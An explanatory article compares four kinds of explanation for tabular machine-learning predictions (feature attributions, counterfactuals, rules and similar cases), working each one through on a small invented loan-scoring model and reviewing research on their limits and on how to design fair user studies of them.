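# Feature attributions, counterfactuals, examples and rules compared: which explanations of tabular predictions help people

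## Four explanations of one rejected loan

Tabular prediction means predicting an outcome from a row of named features. A bank's model takes an applicant's income, debts and work history and returns a score or a decision, and a hospital's model takes a patient's age and test results and returns a risk. Accurate models of this kind tend to be too large for anyone to read. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan requests, most of them with help from a model made of 100 decision trees, which is too many for a loan officer to trace for each applicant.

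Methods that explain a single prediction after the model has made it produce four main kinds of explanation. A feature attribution gives each feature a signed number for its contribution to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the case for which the model would give a different outcome. An example-based explanation shows similar or typical past cases with their outcomes. A rule-based explanation gives if-then conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. Cau and Spano produced all four for the same loan model and showed them to different groups of people. This is unusual, since by their account most experiments have tested attributions, a fair number have compared attributions with examples, and few have tried rules or counterfactuals.

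Explaining one prediction is a smaller job than describing a whole model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the attribution method LIME. They ask only that an explanation match the model's behavior near the case being explained, and they point out that a feature with great influence across all cases may have little in a particular one, and the reverse. Feature importance ranks features by how much each one matters, with no direction for the individual case, whereas an attribution has a plus or minus sign for this applicant. Some experiments test both.

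### The loan model

The bank in this example is fictional, and its model is small enough to check by hand. The model's four features are income in thousands of dollars a year, debt ratio (debt as a percentage of income), years in the current job, and late payments on record.

score = 0.04 × (income − 50) − 0.05 × (debt ratio − 30) + 0.10 × (years in job − 5) − 0.60 × (late payments − 1)

The bank approves anyone who scores 0 or more. The subtracted numbers are the averages of past applicants, so a person who is average in every respect scores 0 and barely qualifies. Our applicant has an income of 45, a debt ratio of 40, three years in the job and no late payments. This gives a score of −0.30, so the bank rejects the application.

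Anyone who has the formula hardly needs an explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. For a large model, software must construct the explanation, usually by feeding the model altered inputs and recording its outputs. The toy loan example shows what the software is meant to compute.

### Feature attribution

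| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 50 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| Debt ratio | 40 | 30 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Late payments | 0 | 1 | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| Total | | | | −0.30 |

The debt ratio lowers the score the most, by 0.50. The clean payment record adds 0.60, which is not enough to offset the 0.90 that the other three features subtract. These four contributions are also the applicant's Shapley values, which the popular method SHAP estimates. In game theory, Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its players, and here the features are the players. The calculation starts from the score for an applicant about whom nothing is known, which is 0, and reveals the features one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when that feature is revealed, averaged over all 24 possible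 orders. In the loan model the order makes no difference, because the score is a sum in which no term contains two features. Revealing the debt ratio moves the score by −0.50 whether it comes first or last. Each Shapley value is therefore the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, a result that Lundberg and Lee state as a corollary for linear models with independent features.

Independence matters when an unknown feature has to be filled in. Suppose that people with low incomes also tend to have high debts. An unknown debt ratio could be replaced with the average for all past applicants, or with the average for those who earn 45. With the second approach, revealing the income already raises the expected debt, so income receives part of the negative contribution that the table assigns to debt. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these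 methods, that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. The choice of reference group also changes the contributions. Against a group with an average debt ratio of 35, debt would contribute −0.25 instead of −0.50, but the starting score would drop from 0 to −0.25, so the total would still be −0.30.

Most models are not plain sums, so a feature's contribution can depend on the order in which features are added. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a score of A1 + A2 + 10 × A1 × A3 + 10 × A2 × A3, where each feature equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. With all three present, the score is 22. A3 adds nothing if it is added first, 10 if second and 20 if last, for an average of 10; A1 and A2 get 6 each. The number of feature combinations doubles with every extra feature, so SHAP software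 takes shortcuts. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, switches off sets of features by substituting reference values, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear formula to the results with one coefficient per feature. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes the same procedure as a local linear approximation with squared error. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With four features, a trial with one or three features switched on gets a weight of 0.25 and a trial with two gets 0.125. The formula must match the all-on and all-off trials exactly, which forces the contributions to add up to the prediction. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the branching structure to compute the values exactly and fast.

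LIME generates altered copies of the applicant, has the model score each copy, and fits a linear formula limited to a few features, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. If LIME were fitted to the raw loan score with all four features allowed, it would recover the bank's own weights; with a limit of two features, it would have to drop two. On a model with bends and thresholds, the explanation depends on how wide a neighborhood LIME uses and which copies it happens to draw. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to that sampling noise because distant copies count for little. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's designers picked its weights by rule of thumb, so its contributions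 need not add up to the prediction.

Two attribution methods can therefore give different numbers for the same prediction even if neither contains an error. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An experiment on "feature attribution" tests one method with one set of settings, so I would be cautious about claims that cover the whole format.

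### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant is 0.30 short of approval. Cutting the debt ratio from 40 to 34 would close the gap (6 × 0.05), as would raising income from 45 to 52.5 (7.5 × 0.04) or reaching six years in the job (3 × 0.10). The applicant can't reduce late payments because the count is already zero.

Each of those is the smallest change to a single feature that works. Changing two features by smaller amounts can also work. For example, an income of 49 with a debt ratio of 37 scores +0.01. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) gives the usual requirements. A counterfactual should be close to the original case, and it often helps if it changes only a few features.

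*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, a method that returns several counterfactuals at once because a person who cannot act on one may be able to act on another. DiCE starts from a handful of random rows and adjusts them step by step to reduce a score. The score is higher when the model still rejects the rows and when they are far from the applicant, and lower when they differ from each other. To measure distance from the applicant, DiCE divides each numerical difference by that feature's typical spread and counts any change of category as 1. Finally, it resets small changes to the applicant's own values as long as the decision stays flipped.

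The penalty reaches zero only once a row is some way past the threshold, so DiCE might suggest a debt ratio of 32 for our applicant when 34 would be enough. Users can freeze a feature or limit its range, which is important because DiCE changes features as if they were independent. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advising someone to earn a higher degree and get younger. Their procedure also needs a model with smooth gradients, which a forest of decision trees lacks. Cau and Spano, who showed three DiCE counterfactuals per loan request, presumably used a version that only queries the model.

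Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation differently, as a set of features rather than a target value. Resetting those features to some default, such as the average, flips the decision, while resetting any smaller part of the set does not. Our applicant has two such explanations. Resetting debt to 30 brings the score to +0.20, so debt alone is one. Resetting income or years alone leaves the score at −0.10, but resetting both gives +0.10, so income and years together are the other. The debt explanation would read "credit denied because the debt ratio is above average", without telling the applicant to lower the ratio to 34.

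### Rules, precision and coverage

One rule that covers the applicant is that the bank rejects anyone with a debt ratio of at least 40, an income of at most 45 and at most 5 years in the job. The rule has no exceptions, because even the most favorable person it covers, with a debt ratio of exactly 40, an income of exactly 45, five years in the job and no late payments, scores −0.50 − 0.20 + 0 + 0.60 = −0.10 and is rejected. Without the condition on years, the rule would fail for someone with the same debt ratio and income, six years in the job and no late payments, who scores exactly 0 and gets the loan.

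Precision is the share of cases meeting a rule's conditions for which the model gives the predicted outcome. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. Suppose the bank has 1,000 past applicants, of whom 120 have a debt ratio of at least 40 and an income of at most 45, and the model rejects 108 of those 120. The two-condition rule then has a precision of 90% and a coverage of 12%. If 80 of the 120 have also spent five years or less in the job, and the model rejects all 80, the three-condition rule has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 8%. Adding conditions reduces coverage. A rule so specific that only the explained case meets it is perfectly precise but useless, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Nothing Else Matters*, which presents an early version of the method described next.

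The standard method is Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). The user sets a minimum precision, which was 95% both in that paper and in Cau and Spano's experiment. The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everybody, and tries adding each of the applicant's feature values as a condition. To estimate a candidate rule's precision on tabular data, the program holds the features in the rule fixed, fills in the rest of the row from other rows in the data, and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same. It uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, keeps the ten best for the next round, and returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably meet the minimum. With the invented figures above, the two-condition rule would meet a 90% minimum but not a 95% one.

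The thresholds of 40 and 45 depend on how debt and income were cut into ranges before the search. Anchors requires such cuts for continuous features, and they can be arbitrary, according to the Alan Turing Institute's page about the method. If the software had cut debt at 38 and income at 47, the corresponding rule would have exceptions, since a person with exactly those values, five years in the job and no late payments scores +0.08.

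For a model that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad, Ribeiro and colleagues give one rule with a single condition, a credit score of 649 or less. For middling credit scores, the rule also needs a range of loan amounts. Across combinations of three tabular datasets and three types of model, the average precision of the rules on unseen cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, but the average share of cases a rule covered ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. The rules are worst for cases near the decision boundary. For one person whom an income model placed just over the boundary, with a probability of 0.57, Anchors returned a rule with nine conditions.

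### Similar past cases

Three past applicants resemble ours:

| Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Late payments | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 38 | 3 | 0 | −0.12 | rejected |
| 44 | 41 | 4 | 0 | −0.29 | rejected |
| 46 | 36 | 4 | 0 | +0.04 | approved |

A nearest-neighbor search finds such cases by measuring the distance from the applicant to every row in the training data and keeping the closest few. The main decision is how to combine differences in dollars, percentages and years. Without scaling, the applicant with an income of 44 is nearest, differing by one unit on each of three features. But a year of employment is a larger difference than a thousand dollars of income if most people's job tenures are within a few years of each other. If the standard deviations are 10 for income, 10 for debt ratio and 3 for years, dividing each difference by its standard deviation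 makes the applicant with an income of 47 the nearest, at a distance of 0.28 compared with 0.36. Cau and Spano standardized the features, took the three nearest training cases, and highlighted the values that differed from the current request.

The model supplies the outcomes shown for these neighbors but plays no part in choosing them. An experimenter could instead show whether the past borrowers actually repaid. Cau and Spano showed the model's predictions, as the table above does. They also describe a more elaborate approach, "twin systems", which transfers the complex model's weights to the neighbor search so that two cases count as similar when the model treats them alike. Other methods present prototypes, cases typical of a whole class of outcomes, instead of neighbors.

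### What people want explanations for

A person may want an explanation in order to predict what the model will do with a new case, a goal that Ribeiro and colleagues place at the center of the subject in the Anchors paper. A person may want to understand how the model works, that is, which features it uses, in which direction each one pushes the prediction, and how they combine. Or a person may want to notice when the model is wrong, so that they can turn down one bad recommendation or find out that a diagnosis model has been relying on patients' ID numbers.

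## Working out what each explanation says about a changed case

Suppose the rejected applicant reapplies with something changed. A reader has the explanation of the first rejection, but not the bank's formula, and has to predict the new decision. Researchers call this test counterfactual simulation. Real people may miss inferences that an explanation allows, but it won't help them predict the decision if even a perfectly careful reader couldn't work it out from the explanation.

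The table shows three changes, each starting from an income of 45, a debt ratio of 40, three years in the job and no late payments. One reader sees only the four contributions and their total. Another sees three counterfactuals (a debt ratio of 34, an income of 52.5, or six years in the job). A third sees the three-condition rule with its precision of 100%, and a fourth sees the three neighbors.

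| Changed case | Actual result | Attribution | Counterfactuals | Rule | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60 | +0.30, approved | suggests rejection | approval | no answer | no answer |
| One late payment | −0.90, rejected | rejection | no answer | rejection | no answer |
| Income 47, debt ratio 36 | −0.02, rejected | no answer | no answer | no answer | suggest approval |

If the applicant's income were 60, a reader of the counterfactuals would know that 52.5 would have been enough and would only have to assume that more income never hurts. Most people would accept that about a bank, though the counterfactual doesn't guarantee it. A reader of the attribution sees −0.20 beside income and a total of −0.30. The −0.20 is the effect of earning 45 instead of the average 50, and at 60 the contribution becomes +0.40, which raises the total to +0.30. But the reader could easily take away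 the −0.20, get −0.10, and wrongly conclude that the bank still rejects. A reader who also knew the averages, and knew that the model was a weighted sum, could work out the weight (0.20 over a gap of 5, or 0.04 per thousand) and get exactly +0.30.

The rule no longer applies, since it requires an income of at most 45. Falling outside the rule doesn't guarantee approval, because the bank approves at an income of 60 but rejects an applicant earning 50, who scores −0.10. None of the neighbors earns close to 60.

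The rule doesn't mention late payments, so its conditions still hold after one late payment, and the reader can be certain of a rejection. If the rule met only the usual 95% minimum, the changed case could be one of the exceptions. The reader can also use the attribution, where the clean record contributed +0.60 and losing it gives −0.90. This figure is exact only because one late payment is the average. The counterfactuals don't change late payments, and all three neighbors have clean records, so neither shows the effect of a late payment. Readers could predict the rejection just as well without an explanation, since the bank had already rejected the applicant and a late payment is unlikely to help.

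The third case is the closest call. On the scaled distance, the nearest neighbor is the rejected one with an income of 47 and a debt ratio of 38, at 0.20 compared with 0.35 for the approved one. The approved neighbor had the same debt ratio of 36 and a slightly lower income of 46, but had four years in the job. The extra year is worth 0.10, while the extra thousand in income is worth 0.04. A reader who compares the raw numbers sees a difference of one thousand in income and one year in the job for the approved neighbor, and two points of debt for the rejected one, and could easily choose the wrong neighbor.

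The counterfactuals don't settle the third case because the applicant has only partly met two of them. The debt ratio has dropped 4 of the required 6 points, and income has risen 2 of the required 7.5 thousand. If the model is a weighted sum, these fractions add up to 93% of the required change, which is just short. In another kind of model, adding them might not be valid.

### Keeping an outcome, flipping it and adding it up

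If a case still meets a rule's conditions, the outcome stays the same however the other features change. A counterfactual gives a change that would flip the outcome if everything else stayed the same. An attribution's numbers add up to the score, but they don't establish which changes would keep or flip the outcome. Neighbors don't show which features matter, so the reader has to decide. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly distinguishes explanations that select features whose values guarantee the prediction from explanations that give every feature a relative importance.

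In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish two claims a counterfactual can make. One is that any change to a particular part of the applicant's current data would change the decision. The other is that adopting particular new values would change the decision. They place nearly all existing methods in the second group. Our applicant has no explanation of the first kind, because every feature can also change for the worse. For example, the bank would still reject the applicant if their debt ratio rose from 40 to 41. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an explanation of the first kind. Nor can any method always return new values that guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are. Lowering the debt ratio to 34 would get this applicant approved, but it would not do so after one late payment.

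If a counterfactual is the smallest change that alters the prediction, the reader also learns that a debt ratio of 36 is not enough by itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call such counterfactuals strong. They point out that practical software usually searches nearby for some case with a different outcome, which guarantees nothing about the cases in between.

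### Two objections to importance weights

The largest number in the applicant's attribution is +0.60, for a clean payment record. This was the only feature that counted in the applicant's favor, so a reader who took it as the main reason for the rejection would be wrong. None of the counterfactuals involves late payments.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues' first objection is that a feature can have a large weight in a score and no effect on the decision. Their own example shows this better than the loan example, which shows it only to a reader who ignores the plus sign. In their score, given earlier as A1 + A2 + 10 × A1 × A3 + 10 × A2 × A3, A3 has the largest Shapley value. But if the system approves any score of 1 or more, A3 doesn't affect the decision, because removing it lowers the score to 2, which still passes. The decision changes only if A1 and A2 are both removed.

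An obvious fix is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, with 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval. For our applicant, with unrevealed features set to their averages, the debt ratio now has the largest value, 0.67, while income and years in the job get 0.33 each and late payments get −0.33. But nobody could work out from these numbers that resetting income or years alone changes nothing, while resetting both leads to approval. The second objection is therefore that weights do not show how features combine to produce a decision.

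Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct three scoring formulas for which the decision weights of A1, A2 and A3 are always 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With the formula above, changing the decision requires removing both A1 and A2. With A1 × A2, removing either is enough. The third formula is A1 + A2 − 2 × A1 × A2 − A1 × A3 − A2 × A3 + 3 × A1 × A2 × A3. It gives 1 when all three features are present and 0 when any one of them is missing, so removing A3 alone changes the decision even though its weight is zero.

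The same thing happens with real loan data from Lending Club. Their simulated lender uses a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and denies anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 23%. For one denied applicant, they compute weights for only two features, the loan amount and annual income. Each gets 0.5, and resetting either to its average would win approval. They then make the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now has to change both features to win approval, but each weight is still 0.5.

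The second objection applies mainly to models in which features interact, or to weights computed for the decision alone. In a weighted sum, a reader who knows the contributions to the score and the cutoff can work out which resets flip the decision. Adding back 0.50 for debt raises the score from −0.30 to above the cutoff of zero, adding back 0.20 for income does not, and adding back 0.20 twice does. The counterfactuals in these examples also depend on the chosen default values. One Lending Club applicant asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, which was enough by itself to explain the denial. But the request was only $123 more than Fernández-Loría and colleagues would expect from approved applicants with similar characteristics. With those expected values as defaults, the loan amount dropped out and low income became the only explanation.

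### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) use counterfactuals to evaluate feature attributions. They call a feature's value necessary to the extent that changing it alone can undo the outcome, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the outcome whatever else changes. To measure necessity, they let counterfactual software such as DiCE change only that feature and compute the share of requested counterfactuals the software finds. To measure sufficiency, they take the share it finds when every feature can vary and subtract the share it finds when that feature is held fixed.

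Researchers describe the same counterfactual differently. In Amgoud and Cooper's terms, the debt ratio of 34 is a sufficient reason for a different decision. For Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, the same change in decision shows that the old debt ratio was necessary for the rejection.

In the loan example, the debt ratio, income and years in the job each have a necessity of 1 if the software looks for one counterfactual, and late payments have a necessity of 0. Each feature on its own has a sufficiency of 0, because freezing it leaves others that can be changed to win approval. Freezing all three features in the rule (debt ratio, income and years in the job) gives a sufficiency of 1.

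Mothilal, Tan and colleagues tested the top three features from LIME and SHAP on 200 cases from each of three datasets. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, changing any one of the top three produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three worked almost every time. Sufficiency, the degree to which keeping a feature's value preserves the prediction, was near zero on German-Credit and on Adult-Income, an income-prediction dataset. Changing higher-ranked features did generally flip the prediction more often than changing lower-ranked ones. On LendingClub, the company's loan grade ranked first in 98% of LIME's explanations and 73% of SHAP's, and changing LIME's top feature almost always produced one valid counterfactual.

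They conclude that top-ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. This is a useful warning to readers but a weaker criticism of LIME and SHAP. On German-Credit, one feature is set against seventeen. On LendingClub, the necessity of the top feature falls as the researchers request more counterfactuals per case, up to eight different ones. A loan grade has only seven levels, so changing the grade alone can never yield eight. In the loan model, even features with exact Shapley values have a sufficiency of zero, because there are several ways to get approved.

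The gap between the methods is wider for larger models. In a hospital admission model with 222 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. LIME and SHAP scores had almost no correlation.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the problem with the income of 60. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for a reference group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along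 a path from a reference case to the actual one. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's contributions need not add up in this way.

The theorem needs two assumptions. Part of the reference group, such as past applicants with incomes far from 45, must lie outside the neighborhood the reader is asking about. The class of models the bank might be using must also be rich enough to combine any behavior inside the neighborhood with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

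A reader may want to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that the score rises with income near 45 or that it falls. The reader has one worst-case chance of being right if the first is true and another if the second is true. Under the theorem, a reader who relies only on a complete and linear attribution cannot make these two chances add up to more than 1, the same total as a coin toss gives.

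The proof changes the model far from the applicant. Suppose that only income matters, and that half of the past applicants earn 45 and half earn 90. Here are three models the bank might have:

| Model | Effect of a little more income at 45 | Score at 45 | Score at 90 | Average score | Income's contribution at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | raises the score | −0.20 | +1.60 | +0.70 | −0.90 |
| B | raises the score | −0.20 | −1.00 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
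| C | lowers the score | −0.20 | +1.60 | +0.70 | −0.90 |

The contributions have opposite signs for models A and B, even though both models treat our applicant identically. They are equal for models A and C, which respond to a raise in opposite ways. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any combination of contribution and local behavior.

The theorem limits what a reader can safely infer from attribution scores. Some later papers misdescribe it. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) summarizes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

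It is also a worst-case result over a rich class of models. If the reader knows that the model is linear, the contributions give its weights exactly, as the income question showed. But attributions can mislead even when the model is simple. For one family of curves with a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that one group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions, and proposes attributions for groups of features instead.

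Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and used attributions to guess whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the model's plain slope sometimes did much better. The researchers suspect this is because models of tabular data can be quite simple.

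Part of SHAP's poor result may come from how they read its numbers. They treat a high enough contribution as a sign that raising the feature helps, without checking whether the feature is above or below its average. Applied to our loan model with a cutoff of zero, this reading gets three of the four directions wrong, recommending a lower income, less time in the job and more late payments. Dividing each contribution by the feature's difference from its average would give all four weights correctly. The theorem still holds, since it covers every way of reading an attribution.

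Forests of decision trees, such as Cau and Spano's loan model, fall outside the theorem as stated because their output changes in steps rather than along slopes. Günther and colleagues cover trees and extend the analysis to rules and counterfactuals. They assume that the reader already knows what class of models the bank's model belongs to. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does, and measure a set's complexity by how well it can fit random labels. SHAP and Anchors are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, but informative if there is a known limit on how fast the score can change.

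This standard concerns the model as a whole. A counterfactual that fails it still shows what the model predicts for the one case it describes. To predict any other case, the reader needs background knowledge, such as the assumption that more income never makes the prediction less favorable. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such facts about the model with the explanation, or provide explanations that hold for a region around the case.

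Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. In their example, with 10 features and a limit on the model's slope, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of the models whose output moves by over 1% when a feature changes by 5%. Someone with access to the loan model could answer each of the three questions above with a single query, but the applicant usually has no such access.

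### Attributions as the breakdown of a score

Defenders of attributions can reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from asking how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature, and they blame many misreadings on confusing the two. A loan officer who wants to know why the applicant scored 0.30 below average can get a full answer from the attribution, but not from the rule or the counterfactuals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that importance weights were not designed to explain decisions.

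The reply is right about what the numbers mean, but people also use them to judge what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival, which is a claim about what would happen if the criteria changed.

Other critics dispute the breakdown itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces SHAP's misleading scores to the function that defines the model's output when only some features are known. It recommends keeping Shapley values but replacing that function, and not using the existing versions of SHAP where rigor is paramount. *The Attribution Impossibility* raises a problem that would remain even with correct Shapley values. When features are collinear, meaning they move together, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to the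 model and stable when the developer retrains it with a different random seed. For example, if larger loans nearly always come with larger monthly installments, one version of the model may rely on the loan amount and an equally accurate version on the installment, so the explanation of the same rejection would differ between them.

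## Building a fair comparison between formats

The loan example shows what a perfectly careful reader could infer from each explanation. Only experiments can show how much of that ordinary people infer, and their results so far conflict. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) cites tests in which people did better with rules and others in which they did better with weights. Rong and colleagues surveyed such experiments in 2024 and blamed the inconsistent results mainly on differences in evaluation method, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

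Suppose the bank wants to know which of the four formats works best for its loan officers. Setting up the test takes six steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the wrong format look best.

### Step 1: Choose the outcome

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on new cases. In counterfactual simulation, as with the reapplying borrower, they predict it for an edited case. Rawshan and colleagues instead have people make the edit themselves, changing one feature as little as possible to get a different prediction. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) supplies the edits because that is easier to do at scale. This choice can affect which format scores better. A participant who has read that a debt ratio of 34 would get the loan approved already has an answer to the editing task, while a participant shown the attribution has to work one out.

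Comprehension questions test what people know about how the model works. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys over 100 papers, including experiments in which people had to pick out the important features, estimate the model's accuracy or describe its behavior.

The experimenter can also have people make the decision itself, such as whether to grant a loan, while seeing the model's prediction. This requires cases with a known true answer, such as past loans that the borrower did or did not repay, and separate scores for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

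With only two possible answers, the arithmetic is simple. If the model is right, agreeing with it means being right, so accuracy equals the rate of agreement. If the model is wrong, agreeing with it means being wrong, so accuracy is 100% minus the rate of agreement. Here are two invented formats:

| | Agreement when the model is right | Accuracy when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong | Accuracy when the model is wrong |
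|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 90% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Format B | 80% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

An explanation format can make people rely on the model more both when it is right and when it is wrong, so the overall rate of agreement can't show whether the added reliance is good. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override it only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

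When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, so they counted people as having recovered from the AI's error only if they found the correct answer.

A person who agrees with the model may have held the same view beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore measures reliance against the answer a person gave before seeing the advice, and only in cases where that answer and the advice differ. Cohen and colleagues also recorded answers before giving any help in their first experiment, in which 27 people solved visual puzzles. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after the AI's answer appeared, and 48.8% after an explanation appeared as well. Without the middle measurement,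 an experimenter might have credited the explanation with a gain of almost 12 points that came entirely from the AI's answer.

Asking people for a first answer changes how they decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to commit to a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. If the bank's officers will see the model's prediction straight away, a test that asks for first answers may make every format look better than it will be in use.

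### Step 2: Add the controls

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with 32 trained undergraduates, using movie reviews and census-style records of people's incomes. In their forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases. Next, they studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the output for the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal introduced four controls to this kind of test.

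They kept the explained cases apart from the test cases. Our applicant's attribution totals −0.30, which reveals the rejection. A participant who sees that total and has to "predict" the model can score 100% without learning anything, so attributions would beat neighbors for a reason unrelated to understanding. Rawshan and colleagues instead showed participants the explanation of the test case but hid its prediction, so people had to do the calculation or trace the rules themselves. In counterfactual simulation, the explained case can stay in view because the question is about the edited version. But the experimenter should make sure that a counterfactual explanation doesn't describe the same edit.

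The participants also first saw the example cases without explanations, which gave Hase and Bansal a baseline. People can learn a good deal about a model from 16 cases and their predictions. Without the baseline, Hase and Bansal would have counted that learning as an effect of the explanations.

They included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which prevents knowledge of the world from being mistaken for knowledge of the model. Their income model was right about 83% of the time, so a participant who knew nothing about the model but always guessed the true outcome would match its predictions on about 83% of ordinary cases. On a balanced set, the same participant would match only 50%. In a preliminary study, Rawshan and colleagues addressed the same problem by disguising the outcomes, so participants who classified mushrooms saw "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of "poisonous" and "edible".

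Finally, Hase and Bansal required an answer on every item. The three-condition loan rule covers 8% of applicants and is never wrong about them. If participants could skip questions, those with the rule might answer only for that 8% and get a perfect score. Having to guess on the rest would bring their score down to about 54%. Requiring every answer prevents a narrow explanation from outscoring broader ones only because people skipped the cases it didn't cover.

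Some later studies have left these controls out. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports a forward simulation test on text in which participants saw explanations of the test items themselves. The researchers chose items on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time.

#### A second look at the same cases

Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the second round is due only to the explanations, but I don't think their design supports this. By the second round, participants had read the 16 examples twice and attempted the test cases once, and no group went through the same steps without explanations. Part of any gain could therefore come from practice.

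People can improve a lot through practice alone. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), average error fell between the practice and test sections by 11.3% for people who received no explanations, 14.5% for people with the most useful explanations, and 9.3% for people with placebo explanations. If we looked only at the group with useful explanations, we might attribute the whole 14.5% to the explanations, although the group without explanations achieved most of that improvement too.

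Regression to the mean is a related problem, because a group that did badly in the first round through bad luck will tend to do better in the second. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups that started above or near the average.

Comparisons between formats are more reliable than claims about a single format, because every group saw the examples twice. If the group with attributions improves by 11 points and the group with rules by 5, practice alone probably doesn't explain the difference, if the experimenter assigned people at random and the groups are large enough. To find out whether either format helps, the bank needs a control group that reads the examples and answers twice without explanations. If that group improves by 6 points, the attributions have added 5 points and the rules have added nothing.

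### Step 3: Give each group comparable information

If the bank's application form had eleven features instead of four, three neighbors would amount to 33 values and three outcomes, an attribution to eleven signed numbers, and a rule to about three lines. Neighbors might then do best because participants saw three more of the model's predictions than anyone else, or the rule might do best because people had the patience to read it. Showing more doesn't always help, however. *A Comprehensive Perspective* cites a 100-person experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

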